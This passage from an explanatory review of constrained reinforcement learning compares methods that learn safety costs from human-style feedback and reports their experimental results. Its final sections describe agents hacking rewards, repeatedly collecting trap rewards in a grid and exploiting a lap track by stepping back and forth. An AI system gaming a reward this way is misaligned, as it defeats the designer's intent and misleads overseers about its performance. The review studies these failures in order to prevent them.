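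Liu and colleagues propose representing the doubt explicitly, with a network that outputs a probability distribution over how permissible an action is instead of a single number. For example, Beta(1, 1) and Beta(50, 50) both have a mean of 0.5, but their standard deviations are 0.29 and 0.05. A wide distribution could show that the algorithm has little evidence about the detour. The designer would still have to decide whether the agent may take it.

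Researchers use artificial constraints to test methods that infer constraints from recorded behavior, because the exact limits that human drivers observe are unknown. With recordings of real traffic, they could not check whether an algorithm had recovered those limits.

### Labels that make safe steps look costly

Someone who cannot demonstrate a task may still be able to recognise a bad attempt at it. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) divides the agent's trajectories into segments and asks an evaluator whether each segment contains anything unsafe. The algorithm then gives every step the label of its segment and trains a network to predict the labels. A step has a cost of 1 if it occurs more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones, and 0 otherwise.

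Suppose a robot often crosses a harmless patch of floor on its way to a hazard. Of 100 equally long segments that include the patch, 60 also include the hazard. The network estimates a 40% probability that the patch is safe, so the patch gets a cost of 1 and the robot learns to avoid it. The opposite mistake can't occur if the labels are accurate, because an unsafe step never appears in a segment labelled safe. Learned costs are therefore never too low, so a policy that meets the limit on the learned cost also meets it on the true cost.

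That guarantee requires enough feedback to cover every state and a network that learns the labels perfectly, so in practice it holds only approximately. In a task called Point Circle, which allowed no unsafe steps, an average of 1.9% of the agents' steps were unsafe, compared with 0.4% for the best agent trained on the true cost.

Other results showed the same excessive caution. In Car Circle, where each label covered a whole episode, agents trained on learned costs had an average return of 9.37, while the best agent trained on the true cost earned 14.34. Part of this difference comes from comparing an average with a best run. Performance improved when the cost limit was raised to compensate, but the right increase depends on the size of the overestimate, which the designer doesn't know, and too large an increase voids the guarantee.

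Chirra and colleagues also transferred costs learned with the simple Point robot to the four-legged Doggo. In the Circle task, Doggo had a return of 2.00 and broke the rule in 0.18% of steps with the transferred cost, compared with 2.69 and 0.63% with the true cost. A cost that is a little too high would be expected to reduce both return and violations, although each figure averages only three runs.

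### Comparisons that make rare disasters look cheap

Another form of feedback can produce costs that are too low. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, study methods in which an evaluator says which of two trajectories is safer and whether each one is acceptable. The usual Bradley–Terry model gives each trajectory a learned cost Ĉ and predicts the evaluator's choice from the difference:

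P(trajectory 1 preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(Ĉ₁ − Ĉ₂))

A trajectory counts as unsafe if Ĉ is above zero. The constraint applies to the average, which the model can get wrong even if it ranks every trajectory correctly.

For example, suppose the true limit on average cost is 20, and a robot has a cost of 10 in nine episodes and 150 in the tenth. Its average is 24, so it breaks the limit. If we rescale costs so that the limit is zero and each unit is 10 units of true cost, the good episodes score −1 and the bad one 13, for an average of 0.4. Suppose the model has learned −1 for the good episodes but only 5 for the bad one. It ranks and classifies all ten correctly, and it already gives the bad episode a 99.3% probability of being unsafe, so training does little to raise the 5 any further. The average of the learned scores is −0.4, so the robot appears to comply.

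True costs often have this shape, because one accident tends to lead to others. As a remedy, Li and colleagues add a *dead zone*, training the model to score unsafe trajectories above some positive number δ instead of just above zero. They also reward the model for spreading out its scores and collect some new labels while the policy trains.

Their experiments provide a good test of what a wrong cost function does, because agents trained on different learned costs are all scored on the true cost. The table gives the return and the true cost for three navigation tasks:

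| Cost used in training | Goal, limit 20 | Push, limit 35 | Button, limit 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 23.50 / 20.70 | 4.77 / 36.17 | 8.96 / 38.25 |
| Standard comparisons | 24.26 / 26.97 | 4.09 / 41.85 | 9.01 / 50.78 |
| Comparisons with the full remedy | 23.41 / 18.50 | 3.20 / 34.86 | 8.73 / 37.51 |
| Segment labels, as in Chirra and colleagues | 5.78 / 8.20 | 1.07 / 20.05 | −2.01 / 4.26 |

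According to Li and colleagues, every agent settled on a policy that satisfied the constraint it had trained on. Their true costs still ranged from a tenth of the limit to about a third above it. The errors are in the directions theory predicts, too low for standard comparisons and too high for segment labels. The poor returns in the last row probably depend on how coarse the labels were. When Chirra and colleagues labelled every step of a similar Goal task, their agents came close to the limit and earned nearly as much as agents trained on the true cost.

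The dead zone did not keep the true cost within the limit on either task when the team trained the cost model only in advance, without new labels. The true cost was 22.70 on Goal and 37.48 on Push.

The team also trained agents on Goal using the standard learned cost with limits of 18, 15 and 10 instead of 20. Lower limits reduced the true cost, but the trade-off with return was worse than under the full remedy. Li and colleagues add that a designer would not know how far to lower the limit, since the true limit exists only in the evaluator's judgements. Their own method has a similar setting, the size of the dead zone, which did too little at 0.1 and made the agent overcautious at 2. They adjust it during training by comparing the predicted share of unsafe episodes with the labelled share, and a designer could try adjusting the limit in the same way.

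### Learning without a cost or a limit

Chirra and colleagues assume that the designer knows the cost limit. Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, assume only that someone can accept or reject a trajectory, or the part completed so far. Their network reads a trajectory step by step and gives each step a factor between 0 and 1. The product of the factors is the estimated probability that the trajectory is still acceptable. For three steps with factors of 0.99, 0.60 and 0.99, the probability is 59%. Taking the negative logarithm of each factor turns the product into a sum of costs, 0.01, 0.51 and 0.01, so nearly all the cost falls on the second step.

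The designer chooses how often trajectories should be acceptable, for example 90% of the time, and the average total cost must then stay below −log 0.9, or 0.105. An agent that meets this limit also meets the 90% goal, provided that the network's probabilities are accurate, but an agent can meet the goal and still exceed the limit. If nine out of ten trajectories are certain to be acceptable and the tenth has a 1% chance, the average probability is 90.1%, but the average cost is 0.46.

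In eight simulated tasks with a hidden cost limit of 25, agents trained this way had average true costs between 11.3 and 24.1. A simpler method with the same information exceeded the limit in five of the eight. In HalfCheetah and a two-legged walking task, the first method's returns were about a fifth lower than those of agents trained on the true cost. It also needed about 2,700 to 5,800 labelled trajectories.

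Low and colleagues don't claim to recover the hidden cost function. Their method assigns little cost to a step in a rejected trajectory if similar steps are also common in accepted ones, whatever the step's true cost. They also assume that later steps can't undo a violation. A rule that the torso must never sink below 0.9 m fits this assumption, but a rule about average height doesn't, because a leap after a crouch can restore the average.

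Someone watching the bouncing walker would probably reject it without having to say whether the fault lay in the quantity, the limit, the aggregation or an omission. This is the strongest reason to learn constraints from human judgement. The main experiments hardly test it, because the labels came from a program that applied the true cost and so contained none of the errors a person might make, such as overlooking the robot's feet or judging inconsistently. Low and colleagues ran one small study in which a person labelled 100 trajectories per training run according to whether HalfCheetah fell over. Their method had fewer violations than the alternatives, but a fall is much easier to recognise than a subtle exploit.

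### Correct costs and low predictions

An agent can break a limit even when its cost function is right, because the policy usually learns from a critic's predictions of future cost. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) found in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that these predictions tend to be too low. An agent that has exceeded its limit looks for actions with a low predicted cost, and the critic has underestimated the cost of many of them.

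Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 10, and the critic predicts either 8 or 12 for each, independently and with equal probability. The lower of the two predictions is 8 three times out of four, and its average is 9. With ten such actions, the lowest prediction is almost always 8. The critic's predictions for later states are its training targets for earlier ones, so the error spreads backwards through the task.

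Gao and colleagues measured the bias by comparing predicted costs with actual costs averaged over 1,000 episodes. The critics consistently underestimated costs, both in CPO and in the PID method of Stooke and colleagues. To correct this, Gao and colleagues store recently visited unsafe states and add an extra cost to states that resemble them, reducing it when predictions become too high. This brought the predictions closer to the true values and led to fewer violations during training, with returns similar to or better than those of other methods.

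Replacing the extra cost with a constant reduced the return, and a constant of 5 produced more violations than a constant of 3. This is plausible, since raising all predictions equally doesn't change which action has the lowest predicted cost. The evidence that low predictions cause the violations is less conclusive, because an extra cost near known hazards would make a robot more careful even if its critic had been accurate.

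This fault is less likely to mislead a designer than the ones in the walker example, because the environment still records the correct cost. The violations appear in the log, and a multiplier updated from measured costs responds to them. When the cost function itself is wrong, the violations are missing from the log and the multiplier doesn't respond to them.

### Meeting every constraint and still gaming

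*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* objects that safety constraints don't repair a wrong reward. This is correct as a claim about what can happen, since a walker with ideal limits on its posture and feet could still exploit a faulty speed sensor.

The paper also reports an experiment that appears to support the objection. In a 10 × 10 grid, an agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching a goal, while three trap squares give a reward of 4 per visit although the designer wants the agent to avoid them. Over the last 100 episodes of training, an ordinary agent visited traps about 4,290 times and an agent trained with CPO about 4,301 times. Both averaged roughly 43 visits per episode, for a reward of about 172, so they were collecting the trap reward repeatedly, like the agent on the lap track. The paper's proposed method, which gives rewards less weight when its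 value estimates or its simulated annotators disagree, reduced the visits to 274.

The relevance of this result to constraints depends on CPO's cost function. If the cost did not count trap visits, the constraint gave CPO no incentive to avoid them, and the result only illustrates the objection. If it did count them, CPO failed to enforce its constraint, which is a different problem. The counts are also uncertain, since *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* elsewhere reports 141 visits for its baseline and 10 for its own method on a grid of the same size. The proposed method's average reward was only 1.23 per episode, which suggests that its agent seldom reached the goal either.

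On the lap track, forbidding anticlockwise moves ended the gaming without any change to the reward, because the constraint expressed the part of the designer's intention that the reward left out. A constraint can even be easier to write than a better reward. Rewarding only clockwise moves onto a tile would not have helped, since the agent could step back from the tile and earn the reward again by moving clockwise onto it.

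The answer depends on how strict the constraint is. For example, an agent might have 200 steps on a track of 40 tiles, four of which give a reward of 3. Each anticlockwise move lets the agent leave a rewarded tile and collect its reward again on the next step.

| Anticlockwise moves allowed | Reward from laps | Reward from stepping back and forth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 0 | 60 |
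| 20 | 48 | 60 | 108 |
| 100 | 0 | 300 | 300 |

If the designer allows one move in ten to be anticlockwise, perhaps to let the agent back away from an obstacle, the agent gets more than half of its reward from the exploit. Requiring at least four laps would permit exactly the same behaviour. The agent does what the designer wants only if the designer bans anticlockwise moves completely or requires at least five laps.

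A constraint can therefore stand in for a missing intention if it rules out every exploit that raises the reward and still permits good behaviour. On a track with two possible moves, a designer can check this by hand. A robot with a dozen motors has far more ways to comply, and the designer would have to know the exploit or at least measure something it disturbs. Demonstrations can reduce the need to know the exploit in advance, because the algorithm looks for high-reward behaviour that the expert avoided. But it can only forbid differences it can observe. If its only record of the walker came from the sensor that reads once a second, an expert's level walk and the robot's bouncing would look the same.
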